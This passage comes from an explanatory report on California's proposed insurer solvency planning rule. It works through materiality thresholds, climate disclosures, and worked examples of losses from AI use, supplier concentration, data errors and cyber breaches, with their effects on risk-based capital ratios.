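Insurers that write an ORSA already have a list of material risks and some estimates of losses in stressed conditions. Many also have a cut-off for materiality they can adapt. The NAIC's climate survey follows the recommendations of the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures (TCFD), an international body whose standard format for climate reporting covers governance, strategy, risk management, and metrics and targets. The survey covers risks up to 30 years ahead and what insurers do to encourage policyholders to manage their climate risks, so the answers can help with the portfolio as well as the assessment.

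| Needed for the planning rule | Usable from an ORSA | Usable from the climate survey | Likely gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mitigation portfolio | Little | Efforts to encourage policyholders to reduce climate risks | Data on individual policies and on performance |
| Technology and data risks | Cyber and operational risks | Almost nothing | Effects beyond the business plan |
| Physical climate risks | Estimates of catastrophe losses | Descriptions of risks and scenarios | Dollar estimates for 2040 and 2050 |
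| Transition risks | Some investment risks | Descriptions of exposed investments | Effects on future premium |
| Other increasingly volatile risks | Litigation and economic risks | Almost nothing | A view of volatility over 20 years |

The example insurer is large enough for the climate survey but may be exempt from the ORSA. If it is exempt, it would have some text on climate to start from but nothing comparable on technology.

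If an insurer belongs to a group, its ORSA may describe the group as a whole and leave out risks that are material to that insurer. For example, the Illinois insurer from the previous section has a small California subsidiary. A $20 million loss would be trivial for the group, so the group's ORSA might not mention the risk that could cause it. But if the subsidiary has $60 million of capital, it would lose a third of that capital. The subsidiary can use the group's method for deciding which risks are material, but it needs to set its own cut-off.

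Survey answers may also be too vague to reuse. *Ceres supports California proposal on long-term insurance solvency planning* (Mixides, 2026) describes a review of insurers' climate disclosures by Ceres, a nonprofit that supports the planning rule. More than 83% of the insurance groups reported on all four parts of the TCFD format, but Ceres considered fewer than 11% of the data points detailed enough to support decisions. Reporting on future plans and targets, which is the material most needed for the planning rule, had become weaker since 2021.

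Insurers should also make sure that their public survey answers are consistent with their confidential ORSA summaries. If a company publicly calls wildfire a minor concern but its materiality assessment shows a possible loss of 17% of capital, an examiner who reads both will want an explanation.

### How much insurers should decide for themselves

Public Citizen and its allies think the rule relies too heavily on insurers' own judgment. In their July letter, they argued that insurers have an incentive to understate their risks because the results may affect how much capital they must hold, and that companies that reported accurately could be at a competitive disadvantage. As precedents, they cited companies that under-reported when they voluntarily adopted the TCFD's recommendations, and others that under-reported under 2010 climate guidance from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).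 That guidance let companies report only the climate risks they considered material. Many responded with vague boilerplate or didn't address climate at all, according to Public Citizen's earlier letter.

The groups would prefer that every insurer above the threshold had to report its physical and transition risks in a standardized way. At a minimum, they asked for a "report or explain" rule, under which an insurer that skipped a category would have to explain why it faced no material risk there. They also wanted insurers to use an established definition of materiality, such as the one from the International Sustainability Standards Board, which writes reporting standards for companies.

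The argument about incentives is plausible, but the link to capital is indirect because the October draft doesn't require insurers to hold more capital when they report more risk. Examiners also review the material in confidence, so an honest insurer wouldn't lose customers by admitting a weakness. But examiners might ask it harder questions and press it to hold more capital, and a less candid competitor would avoid both.

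Confidentiality also weakens the comparison with the SEC's guidance. Companies wrote their disclosures under that guidance for the public and had to consider how investors and lawyers would use them. Insurers have less reason to hide problems from an examiner, but fewer people will notice if they do. The Sabin Center for Climate Change Law (2025), at Columbia Law School, urged the Department to make some of the analysis public.

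Public Citizen's claim that some risks are material to every insurer is too broad. In its letters, it gives the example of wildfire as a material risk for every property-casualty insurer that the rule covers in California. But a company that insures doctors against malpractice claims is also a property-casualty insurer, and a wildfire might barely affect it.

The groups make a similar claim about transition risk, citing the California Department of Insurance's estimate that insurers could lose up to $40 billion on investments in energy and car companies. The Department put the industry's total assets at about $8.2 trillion in 2022. If the two figures cover roughly the same companies, a $40 billion loss would be about half a percent of assets. For the example insurer, the same percentage would be $4.5 million, well below its cut-off. Losses could be much larger at companies that hold a lot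 of oil bonds, so there is a good case for making every insurer check its exposure, but not for assuming the result in advance.

The proposed definition of materiality also has a drawback. The Board's standards treat information as material if omitting it could reasonably be expected to influence investors and lenders, but policyholders need to know whether the insurer will be able to pay their claims. A small chance of the insurer becoming insolvent may matter less to a shareholder with many other investments than to a family whose house has burned down.

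The Department has not defended insurers' discretion in detail. The June notice in the California Office of Administrative Law's register says only that insurers should create "individualized plans" with enough detail for financial surveillance. If the July letter arrived on time, the Department must respond to it in the final statement of reasons.

There is a good argument for letting insurers judge for themselves which risks matter, though. The risk-based capital formula already applies a common template to companies, and the planning rule is meant to find risks that the formula misses. A fixed list of questions would mostly cover risks that the Department already knows to ask about. According to Hilton, Sektnan of the insurers' association argued that managers should concentrate on more immediate risks, because property-casualty insurers generally plan only three to five years ahead and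 longer-term analysis is "unlikely to produce actionable insights". That is more an argument against the whole rule than for letting insurers choose which long-term risks to analyze.

Letting each insurer choose its own cut-off makes it harder to achieve another of the Department's aims, the better "comparability" between insurers promised in the June notice. The wildfire in the example would cost the insurer 17% of its capital, so the risk is material with a cut-off of 5% but not with one of 20%. Two companies with identical exposure could therefore give examiners very different files.

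A "report or explain" rule would take insurers little work, and the October draft comes close to having one. Under the draft, the assessment "shall address" all four groups, so an insurer that ignored one would arguably already be in breach. The proposed rule would add a clear duty to give reasons, which the malpractice insurer could meet with a paragraph about wildfire.

But the rule probably wouldn't do much about vague reporting. Most of the insurers that Ceres reviewed covered every part of the TCFD format but gave little useful detail. The Department could learn more by requiring each insurer to state its cut-off for material risks as a percentage of capital and to list the largest risks that fell below it. Insurers would still set their own cut-offs, but examiners could see which were unusually high.

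## Assessing risks from artificial intelligence

An insurer can use decades of claims records to compare a possible wildfire loss with its materiality cut-off, but it has almost no such records for AI. It could lose money from AI through customers' claims, its own models, its suppliers, its investments or falling demand for its products.

In its October 2025 draft, the California Department of Insurance asks insurers to stress test only climate risks, but they would be sensible to run a stress test for AI too. The scenario would give examiners assumptions to question, which is much more useful to them than a paragraph that calls AI an emerging concern.

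### Claims from customers' use of AI

*Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) notes that businesses now use AI to draft marketing materials and screen job applicants. A rejected applicant might sue for discrimination, or a competitor might sue over a false claim in an advertisement. The business will then ask its liability insurer to pay, under a policy that may not mention AI.

Insurers may owe claims for AI risks that they neither priced nor excluded, a problem they call "silent AI". According to the law firm Fenwick, cyber policies could cover a data breach that involved an AI system, and technology errors and omissions policies, which cover professional mistakes, could cover faulty software. Most insurers' policies still did not mention AI in September 2026, according to *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026).

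Lawsuits over generative AI, which produces text, images or code, are increasing quickly. The Intelligence Council (2026), in *Chubb Is Excluding the Risk Its Own CEO Says AI Will Solve*, put the total in the United States at more than 700, after growth of 137% between 2024 and 2025. This figure counts lawsuits rather than insured losses, and many of the best-known cases are copyright claims against AI developers, which would not affect an insurer whose customers are dentists and builders. In October 2026, John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, still described claims as "very limited", according to Saini (2026), in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*.

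An insurer's exposure depends heavily on which policies it sells. Commercial general liability policies mainly cover bodily injury, property damage and a few other harms such as defamation. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re concluded that most AI risks fall outside these policies, including false statements that a model invents. An insurer that sells mostly general liability may therefore have less silent exposure than it fears, while one that sells errors and omissions cover to accountants, or insures employers against discrimination claims, probably has more.

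Insurers can also face AI claims on past policies, because many liability policies cover harm that occurs during the policy year, however late the claim arrives. An insurer that excluded AI-related harm from its policies in 2026 could still receive claims in 2031 for harm that occurred in 2025.

### The 2026 exclusions and the dispute over them

The Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard policy forms for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. *AI exclusions are spreading through commercial policies* (Recamara, 2026) reports that these exclusions remove generative AI from general liability cover and that brokers have urged businesses to check their policies. Thousands of policies had one by September, according to *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026). At least six large insurers had also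 filed their own exclusions by April, according to The Intelligence Council. Some insurers have gone further and introduced broad "absolute" AI exclusions in errors and omissions (E&O) policies, according to the lawyers Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan.

Insurers have reason to assess AI risks because they can't sensibly price a risk they can't estimate. In Insurance Business' *Are AI exclusions in D&O becoming inevitable?*, an article on cover for company directors and officers, an industry specialist predicted that losses would follow as banks used AI in lending and customer service, and that insurers would then decide their policies had to address AI explicitly.

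Marsh objects to broad exclusions. Doyle said they could create "real confusion and uncertainty". His colleague Nick Studer, who runs Marsh's risk business, argued that AI is often just a new form of an existing risk and that nobody will be able to separate it from the other causes of a loss. For example, a balcony might collapse because an AI tool made a mistake when checking its design and the engineer only skimmed the output. Under an exclusion for any loss "arising out of" AI, the insurer might refuse the whole claim, because courts often read that phrase to require only a slight connection.

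Marsh represents the businesses that buy insurance, so it has an interest in broad cover. Its point about causes is still good, and it will get stronger as AI becomes part of ordinary office software. But the insurers' worry about many claims at once is also reasonable, and Doyle himself said that the industry needed to understand how AI risks aggregate.

In solvency planning, an insurer shouldn't assume that excluding AI from a policy removes the risk. In California, the insurer has to prove that an exclusion applies, courts generally resolve unclear wording in the policyholder's favor, and even a successful defense costs money. Customers can also negotiate exclusions away. Haynes Boone, a law firm that represents policyholders, called some AI exclusions "exceedingly broad" but negotiable in *Policyholder Playbook Episode 53* (2026). The customers most likely to succeed are large ones that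 use a lot of AI, so an insurer that has excluded AI from 80% of its policies may have removed much less than 80% of its exposure.

### A faulty model used by 200 customers

Suppose the example insurer sells liability cover to 200 accounting and consulting firms that use the same AI model, perhaps inside different products. The model has a fault that produces wrong figures for months before anyone notices. Clients bring claims against 20% of the firms, at an average cost of $1 million including legal fees:

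200 × 20% × $1 million = $40 million

Before tax and reinsurance, the insurer's capital falls from $300 million to $260 million. Dividing that by its authorized control level of $75 million gives an RBC ratio of about 347%, down from 400%. The insurer is still far above the 200% level at which it would have to submit a recovery plan. But it has lost $40 million, or 13% of its capital, which is far more than its $15 million cut-off for a material risk.

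This is an example of accumulation, in which one cause produces losses on many policies at once. If each of the 200 firms had an independent 1% chance of a $1 million AI claim in a year, the insurer would expect two claims a year, and the chance of ten or more would be about 1 in 25,000. Suppose instead that claims come only from a shared model, which has a 5% chance of failing in any year, and that each failure leads to claims against a fifth of the firms. Each firm's risk is still 1% a year and the insurer's average annual cost is still $2 million, but it would lose $40 million about once every 20 years. Until the first failure it would have no claims, and it could easily decide to cut its prices as a result.

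The result depends heavily on the assumptions. Each row below changes one of them.

| Change to the example | Insurer's loss | RBC ratio |
|---|---|---|
| No change | $40 million | 347% |
| 5% of firms face claims | $10 million | 387% |
| 50% of firms face claims | $100 million | 267% |
| Claims average $3 million | $120 million | 240% |
| An AI exclusion defeats half the claims | $20 million | 373% |
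| Reinsurance pays everything above $15 million | $15 million | 380% |
| Larger reserves raise the authorized control level to $80 million | $40 million | 325% |

The insurer can also work backwards from its thresholds. The loss reaches the $15 million cut-off if 15 of the 200 firms face claims, but the ratio falls to 200% only if 150 do. The insurer can therefore be fairly confident that a failure like this would be material but would not by itself bring the company to the first action level, unless the claims were much larger or many more customers used the model.

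Reinsurance may help less than it appears to in the table. Under a contract that pays for losses above $15 million from a single event, the reinsurer would owe $25 million if the model's fault counts as the event, but nothing if each firm's mistake counts as a separate event costing $1 million.

A similar problem can arise within one policy. Francis-Pike and colleagues note that it may be hard to tell whether an AI tool's repeated errors are one claim or several. If a firm's tool gets 30 clients' taxes wrong, and the firm's policy pays up to $1 million per claim and $3 million a year, the insurer might owe three times as much if the errors count separately. But each claim would have its own deductible, so if the errors were small, the insurer could pay less. An insurer can check how its contracts count repeated errors before it runs the scenario.

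Insurers cannot derive the 5% or the 20% from claims records. ChatGPT was released in late 2022, so businesses have used this kind of AI widely for only about four years. Even if the chance of a large shared failure were 50% a year, there would be a 1 in 16 chance of seeing none in four years. An insurer would need about 600 years without a failure to show from experience alone, with 95% confidence, that the annual chance is below 1 in 200. The models also change so often that insurers can learn little about this year's product from last year's record.

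The number of exposed customers is much easier to find out. At renewal, the insurer can ask which AI tools a customer uses, which company's model they run on, what the tools do and whether a person checks their work. Until it asks, it can't know how many of its customers share a model.

### Errors and bias in the insurer's own models

Insurers also use AI. *Artificial Intelligence and Insurance Regulation* (Cole, Fier and Marzen, 2026) reviewed NAIC surveys in which 88% of car insurers in 2021 and 70% of home insurers in 2023 were using AI, planning to use it or exploring it. Among home insurers, the figure was 62% for underwriting, 60% for claims and 46% for setting prices. These figures include prototypes, so they overstate use at the time. But by mid-2025, AI agents that work without human input had entered claims handling and underwriting, according to Fenwick's *Tracking The Evolution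 Of AI Insurance Regulation In 2025*.

A model can repeat the same mistake on every policy an insurer sells, while a claims handler who misunderstands a policy affects a few dozen customers. Suppose the example insurer uses one model to price $300 million of its $400 million in premium, and the prices are too low by 6% of that premium, or $18 million a year. If the insurer takes a year to discover the error and six months to introduce new prices, it loses $27 million and its ratio falls to 364%. New prices may take longer than six months in California, where the commissioner must approve most property and casualty rates in advance. The loss could also grow in the meantime, because the customers the model undercharges most have the most reason to buy.

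Errors in reserves are harder to spot. If the insurer's model estimates reserves of $500 million and the true figure is 5% higher, its capital is $275 million rather than the reported $300 million. The RBC charge for reserves is also too low, because it is based on reported reserves. The insurer would still report a ratio of 400%.

Actuaries' usual checks may not catch such errors in a generative model. *Actuarial AI governance is lagging as adoption accelerates* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that exploratory research by MIT and the Society of Actuaries found these checks were under strain. Actuaries designed them for deterministic models, which always give the same output for the same input. One simple extra check is to run the same claims files through a generative model several times and record how much the estimates differ.

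An insurer can also lose money if its models treat people unlawfully. In *Huskey v. State Farm Fire & Casualty Company*, Black homeowners sued over the company's tools for detecting fraud and processing claims. According to Cole and colleagues, the case involves a roof damage claim that State Farm allegedly handled very differently from a White neighbor's claim for similar damage. The plaintiffs argue that the company's algorithms produced statistically significant racial disparities, not that it intended to discriminate. In 2023 the court dismissed part of the case but let the rest continue under the Fair Housing Act.

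That ruling decided only whether the case could proceed, not whether State Farm discriminated. But if a statistical pattern can support a lawsuit, the possible cost rises with the number of claims the tool has processed, so the risk extends across a whole book of policies. That number can be very large in health insurance. Patients sued Cigna, in *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, after reports that it used an algorithm to reject claims without a doctor's review. ProPublica had reported more than 300,000 rejections in two months.

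State Farm could absorb a loss that would be serious for a smaller company. If the example insurer had to reopen 4,000 home claims and pay an average of $3,000 more on each, it would pay an extra $12 million. Legal costs of $5 million would bring the total to $17 million, slightly above its cut-off.

### Dependence on a few suppliers

Few insurers build their own large AI models, and most of their software vendors do not either. In late 2025, the investment firm Menlo Ventures estimated that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had 88% of the market for supplying businesses with large language models through programming interfaces. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, so the exact figure may be unreliable, but the market is clearly concentrated. An insurer that buys its pricing, claims and customer service tools from three vendors may still depend on one model.

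In the ordinary course of business, a supplier can have an outage, raise its prices, be sold or retire a model that the insurer has spent a year testing. In November 2026, Microsoft was trying to end one of Outlook's longest outages ever, according to a headline in Insurance Journal. In July, Claims Journal reported that CCC Intelligent Solutions, whose software many car insurers use to estimate repairs, was exploring a sale.

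A short outage probably wouldn't threaten an insurer's solvency. If the example insurer lost its claims system for a month and hired 60 temporary staff at $12,000 each, it would pay $720,000. A longer outage could be more serious, because California generally gives insurers 40 days after receiving proof of a claim to accept or deny it, and late decisions can lead to penalties and lawsuits. Even so, losses from an outage alone would be unlikely to reach $15 million.

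Concentration matters more because it links risks that look separate. If the model that prices the insurer's policies is also the one that its 200 business customers use, a single fault could cause both the $40 million of claims and a year of underpricing. (Suppliers can also give attackers a way into an insurer's systems, which is a cyber risk.)

The October draft requires an insurer to name the outside firms it hires to analyze climate and technology risk, but not the suppliers of its other AI systems. The Department is collecting some information about those suppliers separately. In November 2026, it began a survey of insurers' AI use, including the role of outside vendors, with responses due on December 30, according to Insurance Journal's *California Seeks Insurer Input on AI Use, Public Workshop Planned* (2026).

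An insurer could turn its survey answers into a register of suppliers. For each system, the register would list the system's work, the underlying model, how long a replacement would take and how much the supplier must pay if the system fails. That amount can be small, because software contracts often cap the supplier's liability at about a year's fees.

### Investments in AI companies and data centers

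Insurers may invest in AI without intending to, because ordinary stock index funds hold many shares in chipmakers and cloud computing companies, and bond portfolios increasingly include debt that pays for data centers. These projects can be very large. In November 2026, Insurance Journal reported that SpaceX planned a $24 billion data center and gas plant in Texas.

Long-term debt is especially relevant to a plan that runs to 2050. In October 2025, Meta and funds managed by Blue Owl Capital announced a $27 billion venture to build a data center in Louisiana. Investors bought bonds that mature in 2049, but Meta's initial lease runs for only four years, with options to extend it. Meta has guaranteed part of the site's value for the first 16 years of operation, which gives bondholders some protection if Meta leaves early. In the 2040s, repayment will depend much more on whether there is still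 demand for a data center built in the 2020s.

Some of this lending is hard to see from outside. *NAIC targets $1.2 trillion in insurer private credit with tighter solvency rules* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that US insurers hold about $1.2 trillion of private credit, or loans that don't trade on public markets. That total covers loans to every kind of borrower, so it doesn't show how much insurers have lent to AI projects. The NAIC's new checks focus on credit ratings, valuations and offshore reinsurance. An insurer has to work out its own lending to AI projects from its holdings, including what its funds own.

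Suppose the example insurer has $100 million in index funds, with 35% of it in companies whose value depends on AI. If those shares fall by 40%, the insurer loses $14 million. If it also has $40 million of data-center bonds and writes them down by a quarter, it loses another $10 million. The combined loss of $24 million would bring its ratio to 368%. Neither loss alone reaches the cut-off, but a collapse in AI spending would probably cause both.

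The bond losses might appear late in the insurer's accounts. A property-casualty insurer generally reports investment-grade bonds at amortized cost, which is roughly the purchase price adjusted gradually toward the amount due at maturity. If the market price falls, reported capital doesn't change unless the bond loses its investment-grade rating or the insurer sells it or writes it down. This method is sensible if the insurer can wait for repayment, but less reassuring if it may have to sell bonds to pay claims.

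An insurer's portfolio could also lose value if AI succeeds. For example, an insurer that has lent to call centers or software companies might lose money if AI replaces their services or products. It therefore needs at least two scenarios, one in which the AI boom ends badly and one in which AI takes business from its borrowers. Even if the final rule requires no investment targets for technology risks, an insurer can't complete its materiality assessment without examining these investments.

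### Lines of business that AI may shrink

Car insurance is the clearest case. In a 2024 study, the reinsurer Swiss Re and the driverless taxi company Waymo compared 25.3 million miles of driverless travel with human drivers' insurance claims. They found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims. Waymo helped write the study, and its cars drove in only a few cities, but the difference is too large to ignore. Prices have begun to change too. In January 2026, the insurer Lemonade announced that it would halve its rate per mile for Teslas while their self-driving software was in control.

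This matters for the planning rule because some of California's largest domestic insurers, including Mercury and the insurer affiliated with the Automobile Club of Southern California, sell mostly car insurance.

Suppose the example insurer collects $120 million of its premium from car insurance, and automated driving reduces the price of insuring a mile by 60%. If automated cars cover 5% of miles in 2030, 30% in 2040 and 60% in 2050, premium falls to about $116 million, $98 million and $77 million, before inflation. Claims fall too, and a smaller business needs less capital, so shrinking doesn't in itself threaten solvency. The problem is overheads that don't shrink with the business. If the insurer spends $20 million a year on offices and systems whatever its size, that cost rises from 17% of premium to 26% by 2050.

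If a company loses a third of its car premium, management's reaction may be the bigger danger. Managers might cut prices to keep customers, or expand into business they don't understand. A good plan would state how far premium can fall before the company cuts its overheads.

The timing is very uncertain. A car can stay on the road for more than a decade, and safety regulators could slow the spread of automated driving. In July 2026, Claims Journal reported that mishaps with autonomous cars had become part of a push for new safety rules. Liability may also move from drivers to manufacturers, which would buy different policies, possibly from different insurers.

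Workers' compensation could also shrink because insurers charge for it largely as a percentage of payroll. If AI lets an employer run its office with half the staff, the premium falls. Claims might fall proportionally less, because the remaining employees may do the more dangerous jobs.

### New products and lower costs

The final rule also covers opportunities from technological disruption, according to Insurance Journal. Under the October draft, insurers would be asked about new insurance products for emerging technologies. The draft lists low-carbon buildings and transport, natural infrastructure and risks particular to California only as examples, so AI products would fit.

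By April 2026, two specialist underwriters connected to Lloyd's of London were covering AI risks that other insurers had excluded, according to The Intelligence Council. Demand for this cover is less certain. In *It may take real losses to sell AI insurance*, Snape (2026) reports that Neil Kessler, who runs the specialty broker CRC Specialty, thinks businesses recognize the exposure but may not budget for cover until they see real losses.

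The earlier example shows how hard such cover is to price. The 200 firms had an expected loss of $2 million a year, or $10,000 each. An insurer that charged each firm $4,000 a year for AI cover would collect $800,000 a year and could go many years without a claim before losing $40 million. It could limit its losses by paying no more than $250,000 for AI claims on each policy. Claims against all 200 firms would then cost at most $50 million, and claims against 40 of them at most $10 million. The insurer would still have to decide which claims count as AI claims, so a lower limit doesn't avoid Studer's objection about mixed causes.

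AI may also reduce an insurer's costs. In July 2026, Claims Journal reported that a unit of Allianz would cut up to 1,800 jobs as it adopted AI. Cole and colleagues cite a McKinsey estimate that companies investing in AI gain 3% to 15% in revenue, though McKinsey sells advice on AI and its estimate isn't limited to insurers. Competitors can buy the same tools, so an insurer may have to pass much of any saving on to customers as lower prices, and may not keep the benefit until 2050.

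### Using existing AI supervision for solvency planning

State regulators have supervised insurers' use of AI for several years, mostly to protect consumers. The NAIC adopted principles for AI in 2020 and a model bulletin in December 2023. According to the NAIC's *Artificial Intelligence*, the bulletin reminds insurers that decisions supported by AI must comply with insurance law. It also sets expectations for how insurers govern AI and lists what regulators may ask for in an examination. By May 2026, 24 states and the District of Columbia had adopted the bulletin, according to an NAIC list (2026).

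The NAIC lists California, along with Colorado, New York and Texas, as a state with its own guidance. California's Bulletin 2022-5, issued in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT's release, concerns racial bias and unfair discrimination in marketing, pricing, underwriting and claims. The state's Department of Insurance has since been gathering information for possible new guidance. It once surveyed more than 50 property and casualty insurers about automated decision tools, according to JD Supra, and its November 2026 survey covers governance, vendors and the effects of AI on operations. A public workshop on December 15 will cover fairness, privacy, human oversight and insurers' responsibility for third-party technology.

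The NAIC is also developing an AI Systems Evaluation Tool, a set of questions that regulators can put to insurers. Its working group discussed the tool at length in December 2025 (Tam, Curtiss and Khajaei, 2025, *NAIC Report 2025 Fall National Meeting*), and about a dozen states began a pilot in 2026. The tool has sections on how much AI a company uses, how it governs that use, its high-risk systems and the data those systems use. The first section is the most useful for solvency planning because it covers systems that could have a material financial effect as well as those that affect consumers.

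Guidance from abroad covers similar ground. In July 2025, the International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS), which sets global guidance for insurance regulators, published a paper applying its existing principles to AI. It deals with governance, reliability, transparency and fairness. The European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority followed in August with an opinion on how insurers should govern AI, including data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. The opinion is for systems that the EU's AI Act does not ban or class as high-risk. (The Act puts AI that assesses risk or sets prices for individuals in life and health insurance in the high-risk group.)

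These documents mainly address whether an insurer uses AI fairly and keeps it under control, while solvency planning is about how much money AI could cost the company. A model can pass every fairness test and still set everyone's premiums too low. One old rule of insurance law covers both fairness and solvency. An insurer that sets rates with AI must make sure they are not "excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory", according to JD Supra's *The National Association of Insurance Commissioners has Entered the AI Chat*. "Inadequate" means too low to cover expected claims and expenses, which is a solvency problem.

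An insurer that already follows this guidance has done some of the work needed to assess risks from its own models and suppliers. It should have a list of its AI systems, test results that show how often they are wrong, and contracts with its vendors. It can add to the list the premium or reserves that each system affects, and estimate the loss from a plausible error. The guidance helps little in assessing risks from customers' use of AI, investments or shrinking lines of business, because none of those involves an AI system that the insurer runs.

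The California Department of Insurance's June 2026 press release says that the planning rule integrates the International Association of Insurance Supervisors' framework for climate risk. Insurers have no comparable set of standard scenarios for AI, so two companies could reasonably produce very different estimates of their AI risk.

Hilton reported in *State insurance regulator on pace of AI rules* that regulators at an NAIC spring meeting conceded that AI regulation had to move faster. Cole and colleagues propose adding an AI supplement to the annual statement that insurers file, so that regulators could follow how insurers' use of AI changes from year to year. The supplement could eventually help with capital requirements, since the NAIC's draft principles for risk-based capital (RBC) favored charges based on figures in the annual statement. But the RBC formula multiplies dollar amounts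 by risk factors, so the supplement would have to include figures such as how much premium each model prices, not just a count of AI systems.

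## Assessing cyber and data risks

Insurers have far more claims records for cyberattacks than for AI failures, but they have never paid for the event they fear most, a long failure at a supplier that thousands of their customers share. An insurer can lose money from attacks on its own systems and from claims by businesses that bought its cyber insurance. Errors in its own data can also cost it money, even without an attack.

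### The rule's data and cyber items

The California Department of Insurance's October 2025 draft lists four data and cyber items without defining them: growing datasets, data quality, data security and cyber security. The last two overlap but are not the same. For example, an employee who emails a customer list to the wrong address causes a data security loss without any attack. An attack that shuts down an insurer's phones, on the other hand, may expose no data.

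If an insurer judges any of these risks material, the draft requires its plan to cover "material risks of disruption". "Disruption" fits a shutdown better than a property database that is slightly wrong for years. But the draft's instructions for assessing materiality don't use that word in the technology item, so an insurer has to consider such data errors in the assessment. Covering them in the plan too would be safer.

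### Breaches at insurers

In June 2025, the supplemental health insurer Aflac detected suspicious activity on its US networks. The breach may have exposed the personal information of about 22.65 million people, according to AJC's *Hack of Aflac potentially affected more than 22 million people, company says* (2025). Aflac (2025) said it had contained the incident within hours and that its systems had kept running. A year later, hackers stole data on about 4.38 million customers and agents of Aflac's Japanese business, according to SC Media's *Aflac Japan data breach affects 4.38 million customers* (2026). This time the company suspended the affected systems, and some customer services were still unavailable in early July.

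The full cost of a breach can take years to emerge because lawsuits are slow. The insurer Lemonade disclosed in spring 2025 that it had exposed driver's license numbers, and a court approved its $10.5 million settlement more than a year later (Simpson, 2026, *Lemonade $10.5 Million Settlement Over License Number Data Breach Approved*). Lemonade said the breach affected about 190,000 people, so the settlement comes to about $55 each. Comcast agreed to pay $117.5 million (Insurance Journal, 2026, *Judge Approves $117.5 Million Settlement in 'Complex' Comcast Data Breach Case*), but its breach affected nearly 36 million people, so it will pay only about $3 each.

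An insurer therefore can't estimate its loss by multiplying the number of people affected by a standard amount. At Comcast's rate per person, a settlement over Aflac's US breach would cost about $74 million, and at Lemonade's it would cost an implausible $1.25 billion. If the example insurer holds data on 400,000 current and former customers, the same rates give $1.3 million and $22 million, and the higher figure is less implausible for a company this size.

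California law could increase the cost. Consumers can sue for $107 to $799 each if a company exposes their unencrypted personal data because it failed to take reasonable security measures. If 250,000 of the 400,000 people live in California, the minimum damages for all of them would total about $27 million. Companies usually settle for much less, but an insurer with poor security would have less bargaining power.

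In a letter to Aflac, the Senate HELP Committee (2025), which handles health legislation, cited an estimate that the average health care data breach costs $9.77 million. That is below the example insurer's $15 million cut-off for a material risk, so the insurer needs to estimate the cost of a severe breach instead of relying on the average.

Suppose attackers steal all 400,000 records and shut down the insurer's systems for a month. The insurer spends $6 million on investigators and new systems, $3 million on notices and credit monitoring, and $1 million on temporary staff. It also settles with customers for $20 each, or $8 million, and pays $2 million in fines. Fines of this size are realistic, since New York collected $14.2 million from eight car insurers in October 2025 over exposed customer data. The insurer's $20 million loss would reduce its risk-based capital (RBC) ratio from 400%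 to 373%. Its cyber policy might repay part of the loss, but the insurer should record the loss with and without that cover, as it would with reinsurance.

A ransom can be a small part of the cost of a cyberattack. After the 2024 attack on its payments subsidiary Change Healthcare, UnitedHealth paid a $22 million ransom and put the attack's total cost for the year at about $3.1 billion. Paying can also be illegal if the attackers are under US sanctions, so an insurer shouldn't assume in its plan that it could end a long outage by paying.

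Growing datasets increase an insurer's risk because a breach can expose any record it keeps. If the example insurer adds 30,000 people a year and never deletes anyone, it will hold data on 520,000 people in 2030, 820,000 in 2040 and 1.12 million in 2050. At $20 each, the settlement alone would grow from $8 million to $22 million by 2050, before inflation, passing the cut-off even if attacks became no more common. Deleting former customers' records as soon as the law allows would prevent much of that growth at little cost.

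### Errors in the data behind prices and reserves

An insurer with wrong data can misjudge its risks even if its models are sound. The example insurer covers 2,000 homes in one foothill county, and rebuilding them all would cost $1.2 billion. If its database places 400 of them in the wrong county, it will think it has only about $960 million at risk there. Expecting a bad fire to destroy a tenth of that, it might buy reinsurance for losses between $40 million and $100 million. A fire that destroyed a tenth of the homes would actually cost $120 million. The insurer would pay the first $40 million, as planned, and also the $20 million above the reinsurance limit, which it hadn't expected to pay.

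The same error would distort prices. If the wrong county has a lower fire risk than the right one, the insurer undercharges those 400 customers every year, and the mistake won't show up in its claims records until there is a fire.

A cyberattack can also leave an insurer's reserves too low, because actuaries often estimate future payments from past ones. Suppose an insurer normally pays half the cost of a year's claims by December 31. In a year when claims will eventually cost $200 million, it should have paid $100 million by then and hold a reserve for the other $100 million. But a cyberattack in the autumn delays payments, and it has paid only $92 million. An actuary who doesn't know about the delay doubles that figure, estimates a total of $184 million and sets the reserve at $92 million. The insurer still owes $108 million, so its reserve is $16 million too low, twice the amount of the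 delayed payments. This makes the insurer look financially stronger than it is soon after the attack has weakened it.

Actuaries know about this problem and can correct for it if someone tells them that payments slowed. The California Code of Regulations' *Reserve Test Method* already requires every insurer to have a method for testing whether its past reserves were adequate. The insurer must describe any claim practices that affect the data, including changes in those practices and its definitions of late-reported and reopened claims. An insurer could extend this description to cover system failures and software changes, then use it as evidence of data quality for the planning rule.

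Larger datasets don't necessarily have fewer errors. An insurer that buys aerial photographs of every roof may correct thousands of old records, and the assessment should mention that opportunity. But if the supplier's software misreads one common type of roof, the insurer will have the same error in every county.

### How one failed supplier affects thousands of policies

A cyber policy's limit caps what an insurer can owe one customer. Hackers stole $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026, according to an Insurance Journal article on crypto insurance. An insurer that had sold such a company a policy with a $10 million limit could have owed at most $10 million. Limits protect insurers much less against accumulation, in which one cause produces claims on many policies.

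Businesses rent computing power from a few cloud companies and buy payment, payroll and security software from a few others. When one of these suppliers fails, its customers lose income at the same time, wherever they are. Many cyber policies cover this lost income. An insurer can limit its wildfire losses by spreading its policies over a wide area, but that doesn't limit its cyber losses if its policyholders all use the same cloud company.

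Insurers model this by first working out which suppliers their customers use, from application forms and from scans of the customers' public websites and email systems. They then choose possible failures, assign each a likelihood and a duration, and calculate what they would pay out on every affected policy. Specialist firms sell models that repeat this for thousands of simulated years, so an insurer can estimate, for example, the loss it should expect to exceed once in 200 years.

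The calculation for one policy depends largely on its waiting period, the number of hours an outage must last before the insurer pays anything. Suppose a customer loses $5,000 an hour, its policy has a 10-hour waiting period, and its supplier is down for 30 hours:

(30 − 10) × $5,000 = $100,000

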